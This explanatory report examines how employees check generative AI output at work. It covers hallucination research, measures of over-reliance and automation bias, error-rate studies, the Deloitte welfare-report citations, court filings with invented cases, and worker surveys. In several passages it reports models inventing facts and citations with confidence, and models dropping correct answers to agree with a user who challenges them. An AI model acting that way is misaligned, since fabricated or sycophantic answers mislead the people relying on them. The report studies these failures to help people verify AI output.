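# Checking generative AI output at work: employees' ability to verify answers and the risk of over-reliance

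## What does it mean to verify an AI answer, and when is reliance excessive?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content in response to a request. Employees use it to draft letters, look things up, analyse figures and write programs, and their employers generally expect them to catch wrong or irrelevant answers. Researchers studied how people check machines long before chatbots existed, mostly in aviation and industrial control rooms and later in hospitals. Much of the vocabulary comes from that work, and some of it doesn't fit generative AI well.

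### Why fluent wording is no evidence of truth

Text-generating AI tools run on language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of writing. During training, the model predicts text, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections when the prediction is off. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then uses these patterns to generate new material in a similar style. Developers also refine the model by rewarding the kinds of output they want. When an employee types a question, the model composes a reply from the patterns it has learned. Many tools also search the web or a company's files before replying, which makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

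A language model that has processed enough text seldom misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so nobody can work it out from the surrounding text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) builds on this difference to show mathematically that producing only valid statements is in a sense harder than sorting valid statements from invalid ones. It also shows that, after initial training, a model's error rate when producing statements will be at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting them. For arbitrary facts, the sorting is close to guesswork. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model at that stage to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

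"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a May 2025 test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author of the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format. Models learn grammar, layout and tone most easily, so the quality of these is very weak evidence that the facts are right.

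Researchers call such output hallucination, meaning plausible content that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no source. Later training has not eliminated it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is partly because most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, so training can reward made-up answers that sound confident over admissions of ignorance. However, Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations had generally become less likely by early 2026, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to findings that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. But employees see the wording of an answer, which may not reflect those signals.

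An explanation attached to an AI answer doesn't make the answer safer to rely on. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model working without intermediate reasoning steps answered "sugar cube" and gave a line-by-line justification, including that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A model that used intermediate steps answered coffee beans, which fit the clues.

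### Accuracy and relevance

An inaccurate answer contains a false statement, a faulty inference or an invented source. An irrelevant answer does not meet the request or fit the situation, even if every statement in it is true. The two can look alike, but they need different checks.

Suppose an analyst at a furniture company asks an AI tool for the size of the office-chair market. The tool gives a figure of €410 million and credits it to a trade association that never published it. A personnel officer at the same company asks for a summary of the travel policy to give to new staff. The tool accurately summarises last year's policy, but the company lowered the hotel limit in January.

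The analyst will discover the problem with her figure if she looks for it in the association's publications. A similar check would find no error in the travel summary, because every sentence matches the document it came from. To find the summary's problem, someone has to ask who will read it and which rules will apply to them. Asking about use would not help the analyst, because the invented figure is exactly what she wanted. Accuracy therefore has to be tested against sources, and relevance against the purpose of the task. Judging relevance also tends to require knowledge that nobody typed into the request, such as the fact that the policy had changed. Relevance is often quicker to check, and there is little point in tracing the figures in a document that turns out to be the wrong one.

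Ordinary users also draw this distinction. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Most of those who described their checking wanted to know whether the facts were right, but others said they checked for relevance, and a number had seen the tool misread their request. The distinction is not sharp. Bengio and colleagues list outdated information about events under hallucination, and an answer that presents last year's hotel limit as the current one is false, whereas a summary with last year's date at the top is only useless. Checking accuracy also takes more than looking up individual facts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that an answer can be fluent and factually accurate and still have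 gaps in its logic, in which case the employee has to redo the inference herself.

Verification means testing an answer against evidence other than the answer itself before using it. This includes opening the cited report, recalculating a total, running code on cases with known results, or asking the colleague who wrote the policy. An expert's own knowledge also counts if she uses it to test the answer. Asking the model whether it is sure does not verify the answer. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research review (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), reports that models often apologise and abandon a right answer when a user challenges it. In one example, a model changes its answer to place the Taj Mahal in Australia. Rereading the answer does not verify it either, though it can help a person decide what to verify. Kelley and colleagues warn that users who check only what looks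 suspicious may skip the answers whose errors are hard to spot.

### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong or unsuitable, and researchers can measure it as the share of wrong answers that a person accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is right, measured as the share of right answers rejected. Appropriate reliance is accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. These terms describe what people do, and Ibrahim and colleagues stress that reliance differs from trust. An employee may distrust a tool and still paste its text into a report to meet a deadline.

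Take an employee who receives 100 answers, 90 of them right and 10 wrong, where "wrong" covers both inaccurate and irrelevant ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

She accepted 8 of the 10 wrong answers, so her over-reliance is 80%. She rejected 2 of the 90 correct answers, so her under-reliance is about 2%. Her catch rate, the share of errors that a reviewer finds, is 20%. Of the 96 answers she accepted, 8 are wrong, or about 8%. The error rate was 10% before she reviewed the hundred answers, so her review reduced it only slightly.

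She also accepted 96% of what the tool gave her, but that rate alone doesn't show that she over-relied on it. A colleague with a better tool might receive 96 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and accept only the right ones. His acceptance rate would also be 96%, with no over-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this objection to the rate of agreement with AI, which eight of those experiments report. To interpret an acceptance rate, we also need to know how many answers were right. If 90 out of 100 are right, anyone who accepts 96 must have accepted at least six wrong ones. A low acceptance rate doesn't show careful checking either. Someone who rejects 40 of those 100 answers at random will on average accept 54 right and 6 wrong ones, so a tenth of the accepted answers are still wrong, and 36 right ones are rejected.

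The quantities fit together in one formula. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *O* the rate of over-reliance and *U* the rate of under-reliance, then the share of wrong answers among those accepted is

*eO* / (*eO* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *U*)).

With *e* at 10%, the formula gives the 8% above. If the tool improves until only 2 answers in 100 are wrong and the employee's habits stay the same, the share of errors in her accepted work falls to about 1.6%, while her over-reliance stays at 80%. Over-reliance describes the reviewer's behaviour, so a better tool can reduce the share of errors in the work that reaches the client without any improvement in checking. A better tool also makes checking harder to measure, because two errors are too few to estimate a catch rate from. This is one reason experimenters plant errors.

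Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only the cases in which a person first decided correctly, then saw wrong advice and switched to it. The reasoning is that when the person and the machine already agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine. If the employee had written down her own answers first and been right on three of the eight wrong ones she accepted, only those three would count. This definition is more precise, but it requires an initial answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. Employees seldom record one at work, since people often turn to the tool because they have no answer yet. The broader measure is therefore more usable in the workplace, although it doesn't distinguish deferring to the machine from not knowing the answer.

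Accepting an AI answer that turns out to be wrong does not by itself show carelessness. Passi and colleagues relay an example from the researchers Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time at some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure and follows the AI has acted sensibly, even on the rare occasion when it errs. She over-relied only if we judge her by the outcome rather than by what she could expect when she decided.

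This does not make checking unnecessary, though, because the comparison leaves out the option of verifying the answer. Verifying is worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes. If one answer in ten is wrong and each error takes two hours to repair, accepting answers unchecked loses an average of twelve minutes per answer. A five-minute check that finds every error is therefore worth making, but one that finds only one error in five is not, because it saves an average of less than two and a half minutes. It is therefore reasonable to call reliance excessive when nobody made a check that would probably have found the error in a reasonable amount of time. The measured rate of over-reliance also includes errors that no such check would have found.

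A yes-or-no grid is hard to apply to long documents. Passi and colleagues observe that most studies treat an output as wholly right or wholly wrong, but a generated draft may be partly right, and an employee may keep two paragraphs and rewrite the third. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such cases by whether the user achieved their goal. That suits a memo better, but it may take days or weeks to learn whether the user succeeded.

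### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own knowledge. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice from the machine, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

The psychologist Linda Skitka helped to establish both kinds of error, and *Automation*, her report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows them. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events on their instruments. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events but failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these directives 3.92 times on average, although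 the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, so an aid can be worth having even when it causes automation bias.

In an office, the analyst who copies the invented market figure commits an error of commission. An error of omission could occur when a tool lists four risky clauses in a contract that has five. The employee compares all four with the contract, finds them correct and signs off. She has verified everything in the answer but missed the fifth clause. A tally of accepted and rejected answers would count the list as one wrong answer at most, and only if somebody else had read the contract. To check for omissions, she would have to go back to the source material with the task in mind, which takes much longer than checking the listed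 clauses.

These findings concern alarms and alerts, and it is unclear how far they apply to fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Willingness, ability and opportunity

To catch an error, an employee needs the willingness to check, the ability to recognise the error, and the opportunity to check. Willingness depends on habit and motive. Ability depends largely on knowledge of the subject. Passi and colleagues expect experts to have what they need to check an output and novices to need more help. Opportunity includes time, sources and access. An employee cannot check a figure against a report behind a paywall, or a summary against a file she has no permission to open. Ibrahim and colleagues list lack of time and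 resources among the conditions in which even skilled professionals accept plausible errors.

Researchers often measure one of these, or a mixture, and call it checking. A survey answer such as "I always check" indicates willingness but doesn't show whether the check would find anything. Experiments can give all participants the same opportunity to check. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students to prescribe for fictional patients, with one dangerous prescription hidden in each case. The students had an authoritative drug reference available on screen throughout and were told to double-check the alerts against it. Without any alerts, they missed the dangerous prescription in 49% of cases. When the alert system failed to flag the dangerous prescription and flagged a safe drug instead, they missed it in 78%.

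Students had the same opportunity to check in both conditions, so the extra 29 percentage points are the effect of the faulty alerts. The 49% is harder to interpret, because a student may have missed the danger by not knowing enough or by not looking. Even a record of who opened the reference would not settle which, since Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people consulted all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

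The same ambiguity applies to the employee who caught two of ten errors. She may have checked only two of the wrong answers and recognised both errors. She may have checked all ten carefully but lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with eight. Or the sources for eight of them may have been in a folder she could not open. Her catch rate is 20% in each case, but a reminder to check would help only in the first.

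## How often are AI answers wrong or irrelevant, and what happens when nobody notices?

The error rate depends heavily on the task. In November 2026, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of a set of elementary questions correctly on a single try. In an audit of an AI search engine two months earlier, about a third of the citations for claims about companies led to pages that would not open or did not contain the figures. There appears to be no late-2026 error rate for office work such as summarising a policy or drafting a letter to a client, so employers have to reason from narrower tests like these.

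### Error rates in late 2026

The elementary questions come from *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test that gave 18 models 544 questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with a first question and three close variants. The researchers tested candidate first questions on five models in May and June 2026 and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once in four tries. The scores therefore probably understate how well models handle simple requests in general.

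Scores dropped when the researchers required a model to be right on repeated tries and on close variants. The five best models then averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer. All five could solve every family when they had several attempts, so they were able to do the tasks, but not reliably. The weakest model in the paper's main comparison scored only 18.6%, so a company's choice of model matters a good deal.

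An employee who finds that a tool got the total right on January's invoice still has little evidence that she can stop checking. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, a batch of 20 questions will contain at least one wrong answer about 46% of the time. Checking may be especially important for invoices, since 73% of the wrong answers in the Google test involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. The test did not use office documents, but reading charts, scans and photographed receipts requires similar skills.

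Perplexity is a search engine that writes an answer and links its claims to web pages. According to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026), a firm called Haus Research checked 1,826 Perplexity citations for factual claims about 210 technology companies. In 34.7% of cases, the cited page would not open or contained none of the figures. Citations for questions about who runs a company did worst, with 44.3% passing. The result needs careful reading, partly because The AI Downside is a website devoted to the faults of AI. A claim can also be true even if the cited page has disappeared, so the audit measured how often a citation was no use for verification, not how often the answer was false.

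Invented references also turn up in finished work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that authors included 146,932 references to non-existent works in 2025 alone. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them. This figure counts errors that authors missed, not how often a model makes them, but it shows that invented references survive even among researchers, who are expected to read what they cite.

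Older figures still circulate and are often higher. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists judge about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced to news questions in mid-2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. For legal research tools, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate at 17% to 33%. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies, so these figures should not be quoted as current rates.

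These tests are a poor guide to how often answers are irrelevant, because they leave out some of the most common reasons answers miss the point. An examiner writes a complete question and knows what would count as a good reply, but an employee may type only part of a question between meetings.

### Why the errors occur

One cause of wrong answers is the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticised, which rewards a lucky guess but not an admission of ignorance. As a remedy, they proposed telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% sure. A correct answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose three, and "I don't know" would score zero. At 75% confidence, a guess then scores zero on average (0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0). At 20%, it loses 2.2 points on average, so the model scores better by admitting that it does not know.

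Ambiguous requests cause errors even when the model has the facts. Suppose a manager at a furniture company asks an AI tool how chairs did last quarter. She may mean the calendar or financial quarter, office chairs or all seating, and revenue or units sold. A colleague would know what she meant or would ask. The tool can also request clarification, but it may answer based on one interpretation instead. Every number in the reply may be right, but unless the reply includes the assumptions behind it, the manager cannot see that her question was interpreted in one of several possible ways.

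An AI answer can be out of date because the model has no information about events after its training ended. Searching the web or the company's files can fill that gap, but it may also bring up documents that have since been replaced. Search software typically ranks documents by how well they match the request, and an old travel policy matches a question about hotel limits as well as the new one does. The old policy seldom carries a note that it no longer applies, so the model can summarise it accurately and still give the wrong limit. Models can also misread the documents they find. The legal tools with error rates of 17% to 33% searched real legal documents before they answered.

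Finally, the tool may have no access to the company's information. In a YouGov survey for Salesforce on 4 and 5 December 2025, 76% of workers said their preferred AI tools lacked access to company data or work context. If an employee asks such a tool how much notice a supplier must give, the tool cannot check the contract. It can give the usual notice period for such contracts, which will sound right but may be wrong for this supplier.

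Salesforce sells AI tools that connect to company data, so the finding suits its business. The survey was also small, with 517 employed people among 1,207 American adults, and it is now a year old. It recorded workers' beliefs about what their tools could access, some of which may have been wrong, and did not count errors. Still, the complaint is plausible, and it bears on relevance more directly than any of the tests above. Of the workers who used both built-in and separate AI tools, 60% expected secure access to company data to improve the quality of their work. It probably would, but it could also give the tool outdated files, such as the old travel policy.

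### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system under which jobseekers can lose welfare payments if they don't meet their obligations. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system's software worked as intended. The contract was worth A$440,000, or about US$290,000, according to Newsday.

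The department agreed that Deloitte could use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the computer code, but the errors that later became public came from a different use of AI. Deloitte explained this use in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Australian Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom-of-information law. Just before the report went out, the team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, for two tasks that Deloitte described as related to publishing. The team pasted in a prepared summary of a Federal Court case and asked for a shorter version. It also pasted in the source list and the draft citations and asked for them to be completed according to a style guide.

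Asking a language model to complete a citation is riskier than asking it to format one, because the model can make up a plausible title or page number if the draft lacks one. A team may think of this as a clerical task and see little need for a specialist to check the result.

Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later, the *Australian Financial Review* sent the department a list of problems that a welfare academic had noticed. In the correspondence that the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released, the journalist pointed to two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, which Deloitte had cited across six pages. Crawford had confirmed that neither book existed. An article by Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either. An article by Terry Carney did exist, but Deloitte had given it the wrong title and used it to support a point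 about modular design, when it argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

The report also contained a made-up quotation from the judge in the court case. Newsday reports that Rudge, the academic, considered this worse than the false references because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department had obeyed the law, and the government would rely on it.

A search of a library catalogue would have revealed the problem with the two books in minutes. The Carney article would have taken longer to check. A reviewer who looked it up would have found a real author, a real journal and the right issue, and would have had to read the article to see that it did not support the point.

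Deloitte's project team was responsible for these checks and had been trained on the importance of reviewing all AI output against the source materials. Deloitte told the finance department that the team had reviewed the output before using it and had corrected some errors but missed others. But six weeks later, in a letter of apology to the employment department, chief executive Joanne Gorton accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts may be true if people on the team looked over the output but nobody carried out the review that the firm's rules required.

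The client was also poorly placed to catch the errors because it did not know that Deloitte had used AI on the footnotes. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, complained that Deloitte's staff had apologised for "poorly transcribed" citations without telling the department that AI had caused the errors. She noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and she asked for the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, just over a fifth of the contract's value. In October, Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that Deloitte would pay a partial refund.

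By then Deloitte had put its chief risk officer in charge of a second review, corrected the footnotes and rewritten the summary of the court case. It maintained that none of this affected its findings, which may be true because much of the project was code analysis. But footnotes let readers check a report without trusting the firm that wrote it, and some of these led to no source for the twelve weeks before Deloitte delivered the corrected version. In November Fortune (2025) reported on suspected AI-generated research in another Deloitte report, a million-dollar one for a government in Canada.

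### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have the same problem, and judges write down what went wrong. A recent American example is *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles corporate cases. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) set out the sequence of events in an order of 1 July.

On 22 January 2026 the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief for the plaintiffs. Five days later the other side pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' counsel admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations before filing. He attributed the lapse to a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected brief, but he only removed the quotation marks from the invented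 quotations and left the claims in place. For example, the brief still cited a 2002 decision for the idea that people who manage companies on behalf of others almost always have a personal stake in them. That decision is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain the idea.

Richard Rollo was responsible for checking the brief because he signed it. Under the court's rules, a signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Will wrote that a lawyer cannot pass this duty to a paralegal, let alone a computer program.

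Rollo knew more about AI than most lawyers do. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, which he used to help draft and condense arguments. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but it had not approved the tool for general use. Rollo gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm (Brinsa, 2026).

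The check failed before the filing and again after the warning. The second failure is harder to excuse because Rollo knew by then which passages were suspect. Brinsa describes the cited cases as real, although the judge also referred to fictitious citations in the July order. Looking up a real case in a legal database shows only that it exists, so somebody still has to open the decision and compare it with the claim.

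A second reviewer doesn't always catch AI errors. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised in April 2026 for AI hallucinations in an emergency motion. The firm told the judge that staff had not followed its AI policies and, according to Insurance Journal (2026), that a secondary review had also missed the inaccurate citations.

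A senior prosecutor in England relied on a court decision that does not exist when she chose to continue prosecuting a child. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her choice six days later. The child's lawyers found the false citation in October, after the prosecution service sent them the written record. The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but held that the error did not change the outcome. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer in an internet search, but the court made no such finding.

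Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps the best-known count of such cases in a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. The total was 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin doesn't think that is many, all things considered.

Many of these filings did not come from professionals. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, when it had 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 concerned people who were representing themselves, and 587 involved a lawyer. The database includes a case only if a court discussed the matter more than in passing, and usually only if the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated content. The court need not have imposed a penalty. The database leaves out false citations that no judge discussed,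 and nobody knows how many court filings involve AI, so one cannot calculate an error rate from it.

Cases became much more common between 2025 and 2026, then began to fall during 2026. Vaquill AI counted 207 American entries involving lawyers in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 in the fourth, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. That seems likely to be part of the explanation, but some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet.

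Even if invented cases are declining, harder-to-spot errors could be increasing, such as real decisions cited for points they don't support. A judge's clerk can discover with one search that a case doesn't exist, but misdescribed cases take longer to find, so fewer of them may reach a database that depends on someone noticing.

In the Deloitte, Delaware and English cases, someone outside the organisation that made the error found it. In two of the three cases, it was a lawyer for the other side, who had a strong reason to check. A market summary that circulates inside a company has no such reader, so if it contains an invented figure, the person most likely to discover it is a colleague who tries to use it.

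### What correction costs

Fines are usually a small part of the cost. In the American lawyer cases for which Charlotin's database records an amount, Vaquill AI found that fines and fee awards together had a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38. Rollo's $2,500 fine would buy only a few hours of a corporate lawyer's time. His error also led to a corrected brief, three letters to the court from the two sides' lawyers, and an order for him and his firm to submit sworn statements about how they had used and checked the tool. Deloitte had to review the whole report again and gave up part of its fee.

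There are few good measurements of how much time employees spend checking and redoing AI work. The most careful one concerns programmers and is already dated. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each of 246 real programming tasks. The 16 developers knew their projects well and mostly worked with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet when they used AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, which would be more than three and a half hours in a 40-hour week. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Current models are far better at programming, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but the study shows that checking can take a noticeable part of the working day even for people who are good at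 it.

Most estimates for office work in general come from companies with a commercial interest in AI. A survey published in January 2026 by Workday, which sells personnel and finance software with AI features, estimated that nearly four of every ten hours saved by AI were lost to rework. Respondents estimated both figures themselves, and people are not very good at judging how much time a tool has saved them. The developers in the programming study believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down. Whether a particular check is worth the time depends on the stakes and on how likely it is to find a mistake.

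People who never used the tool also have to correct some of its output. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Suppose a product manager at a furniture company asks an AI tool for a plan to enter the Danish market and forwards the eight-page result. The headings are sensible and the prose is clean, but the plan does not mention that the company has no distributor in Denmark. A colleague in logistics reads all eight pages, works out what is missing, and either writes to the manager or redoes the plan herself. Checking the plan is harder for her than it would have been for him, because she has not seen his request or the sources the tool used.

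The term "workslop" spread through *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, an article by Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University. Of the 1,150 full-time US employees they surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. Recipients spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance. Based on respondents' salaries, the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or just over $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees, of whom about 41% would be affected.

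This is a vendor survey with academic co-authors. BetterUp sells coaching and training to employers, and a large figure for wasted time helps it sell them. Respondents estimated the hours from memory, and they cannot always tell whether AI wrote what they received. The $9 million also includes some losses that would have occurred without AI, since people wrote empty reports before 2022 and colleagues spent time on those too. To find the additional cost, researchers would need to compare the time people lose to poor AI-generated work with the time they used to lose to poor work of any kind.

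In the survey, about half of the recipients said they saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable than before, and 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy. These findings don't depend on estimates of hours.

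## What do surveys show about workers' concern and checking habits?

Worry about AI in general rose between 2025 and 2026, but Americans' distrust of the information it gives them barely changed. It is unclear whether concern about irrelevant answers changed, because nobody appears to have asked the same question about them in two different years. Two-thirds of workers in one survey say they have used AI output without evaluating it, while three-quarters of people in another say they check, but much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in the questions.

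### Is concern about wrong answers rising?

To find out whether people are becoming more worried about AI, researchers have to ask similar people the same question in different years. The Quinnipiac University Poll, which telephones random samples of American adults, has repeatedly asked how much of the time people think they can trust information generated by AI. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025), 51% of 1,562 adults said only some of the time and 24% said hardly ever. In the March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, 49% said only some of the time and 27% said hardly ever (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

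Trust in AI barely changed, with the two distrustful answers together going from 75% to 76%. The rise in "hardly ever" may well be chance, since the margin of error on a difference between these two polls is at least four percentage points. But more people were using AI for information. Over the same eleven months, the share of adults who had used it to research something rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%.

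Other answers in the same polls did change. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Some of that increase probably came from people who previously had no opinion, because that group shrank from 18% to 11% while the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%. Among employed Americans, the share worried that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. The Quinnipiac polls show growing concern about AI's effects, but they don't show that staff increasingly doubt the answers they get from it. In 2026, 80% of adults said they were concerned about AI, but Quinnipiac gives no 2025 figure for that question.

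Gallup asks young Americans similar questions every year. The 2026 survey covered 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 and ran from 24 February to 4 March, according to MeriTalk SLG. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found that 48% of those with jobs thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. The share who thought the opposite fell from 20% to 15%. The question does not specify the risks, so some respondents may have been thinking about losing their jobs rather than about errors in AI output.

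Gallup also asked young workers whether they would most trust work done by a person without AI, by a person with AI, or by AI alone. Sixty-nine percent chose work done without AI and 28% chose work done with it. Search Engine Journal's *Gen Z Workers Pick Human-Only Output Over AI-Assisted* reports that the gap had widened since 2025. This question is closer to one about quality, but respondents had to pick one option, so someone who slightly prefers unaided work counts the same as someone who thinks AI always makes work worse. Gallup's most relevant finding is that fewer young people than in 2025 expected AI to improve their ability to search for accurate information. That result covers everyone in the survey, including school pupils, and is some evidence of growing doubt about accuracy, though only in one age group.

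The longest comparison is in *Trust, attitudes and use of AI*, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which covered 17 countries in 2022 and 2024. Concern about the risks of AI rose in nine of them and fell in none. The largest increase was in the Netherlands, from 67% to 85%. However, the 2022 survey took place just before ChatGPT came out, as Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* notes. Few respondents can have had much experience of generative AI by then. The comparison also combines many different risks.

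In the latest round, which covered 47 countries, 77% of people were at least moderately concerned about inaccurate outcomes from AI. Inaccuracy ranked tenth among 13 risks, well behind cyberattacks and slightly behind job losses. Yet 54% had experienced or observed inaccurate outcomes, more than for any other risk except the loss of human contact. People seem to regard wrong answers as a common nuisance, which may help explain why general alarm about AI can grow while distrust of its answers changes little.

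Surveys by Coveo, a company that sells AI search software, appear to show that fact-checking is increasing, but it is unclear whether the same kind of people answered each year. In the survey published in June 2024, 36% of respondents said they always fact-check generated answers (Coveo, 2024). They were 4,000 American and British adults who used a computer at work in companies with at least 5,000 employees. SiliconANGLE's *Coveo report finds the employee interest in AI is high* (2025) puts the next year's figure at 42% for a similar group of employees, with 47% for Generation Z and 44% for Millennials. But MediaPost gives the same three percentages for Coveo's survey of consumers, and Coveo (2025) lists a six-point annual rise in fact-checking in its consumer report. Coveo may have used one set of answers in both reports.

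Even if the increase is real, people may be fact-checking more without being more concerned. Someone who used AI for recipes last year and uses it for supplier contracts this year has more to check, even if her opinion of the tool hasn't changed.

In Coveo's 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents said they had come across a hallucination, and almost a third were unsure. In 2025, 49% said they had come across one. According to MediaPost's breakdown, that 49% includes 22% who had experienced a hallucination at work, while others had met them when shopping or in private life. If the 2024 respondents were thinking of their jobs, the workplace figure had changed little.

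### No trend for irrelevant answers

Coveo also produced the figure that people are most likely to cite as evidence about irrelevance, which is that 42% of the information employees access at work is irrelevant (*Irrelevant data wastes hours daily as workplace AI falls short*, Harme, 2025). The figure covers everything employees come across when they look for information, such as old files and intranet pages, so it isn't a measure of AI output. It is also unrelated to the 42% who fact-check. Coveo sells search software, so it has an obvious interest in the finding. According to SiliconANGLE, the figure had not changed much in three years, so it does not show a rise even for workplace information in general.

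Kelley and colleagues came closer to the subject in their May 2025 survey of the American public. A majority of respondents said that generative AI makes each of five listed kinds of mistake at least sometimes, and one of these was failing to follow the instructions in the request. But the researchers asked only once, and an answer can follow instructions and still be irrelevant. The AI tool that summarised last year's travel policy did what the personnel officer asked, but the summary was useless to new staff.

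The claim that workers are increasingly concerned about irrelevant AI output therefore has no direct support, though it could still be true. A pollster could test it by asking employees every year how often in the past month an AI tool gave them an answer that was accurate but useless for the task. Asking about "wrong" answers would mix inaccurate answers with irrelevant ones, because many people would call both wrong.

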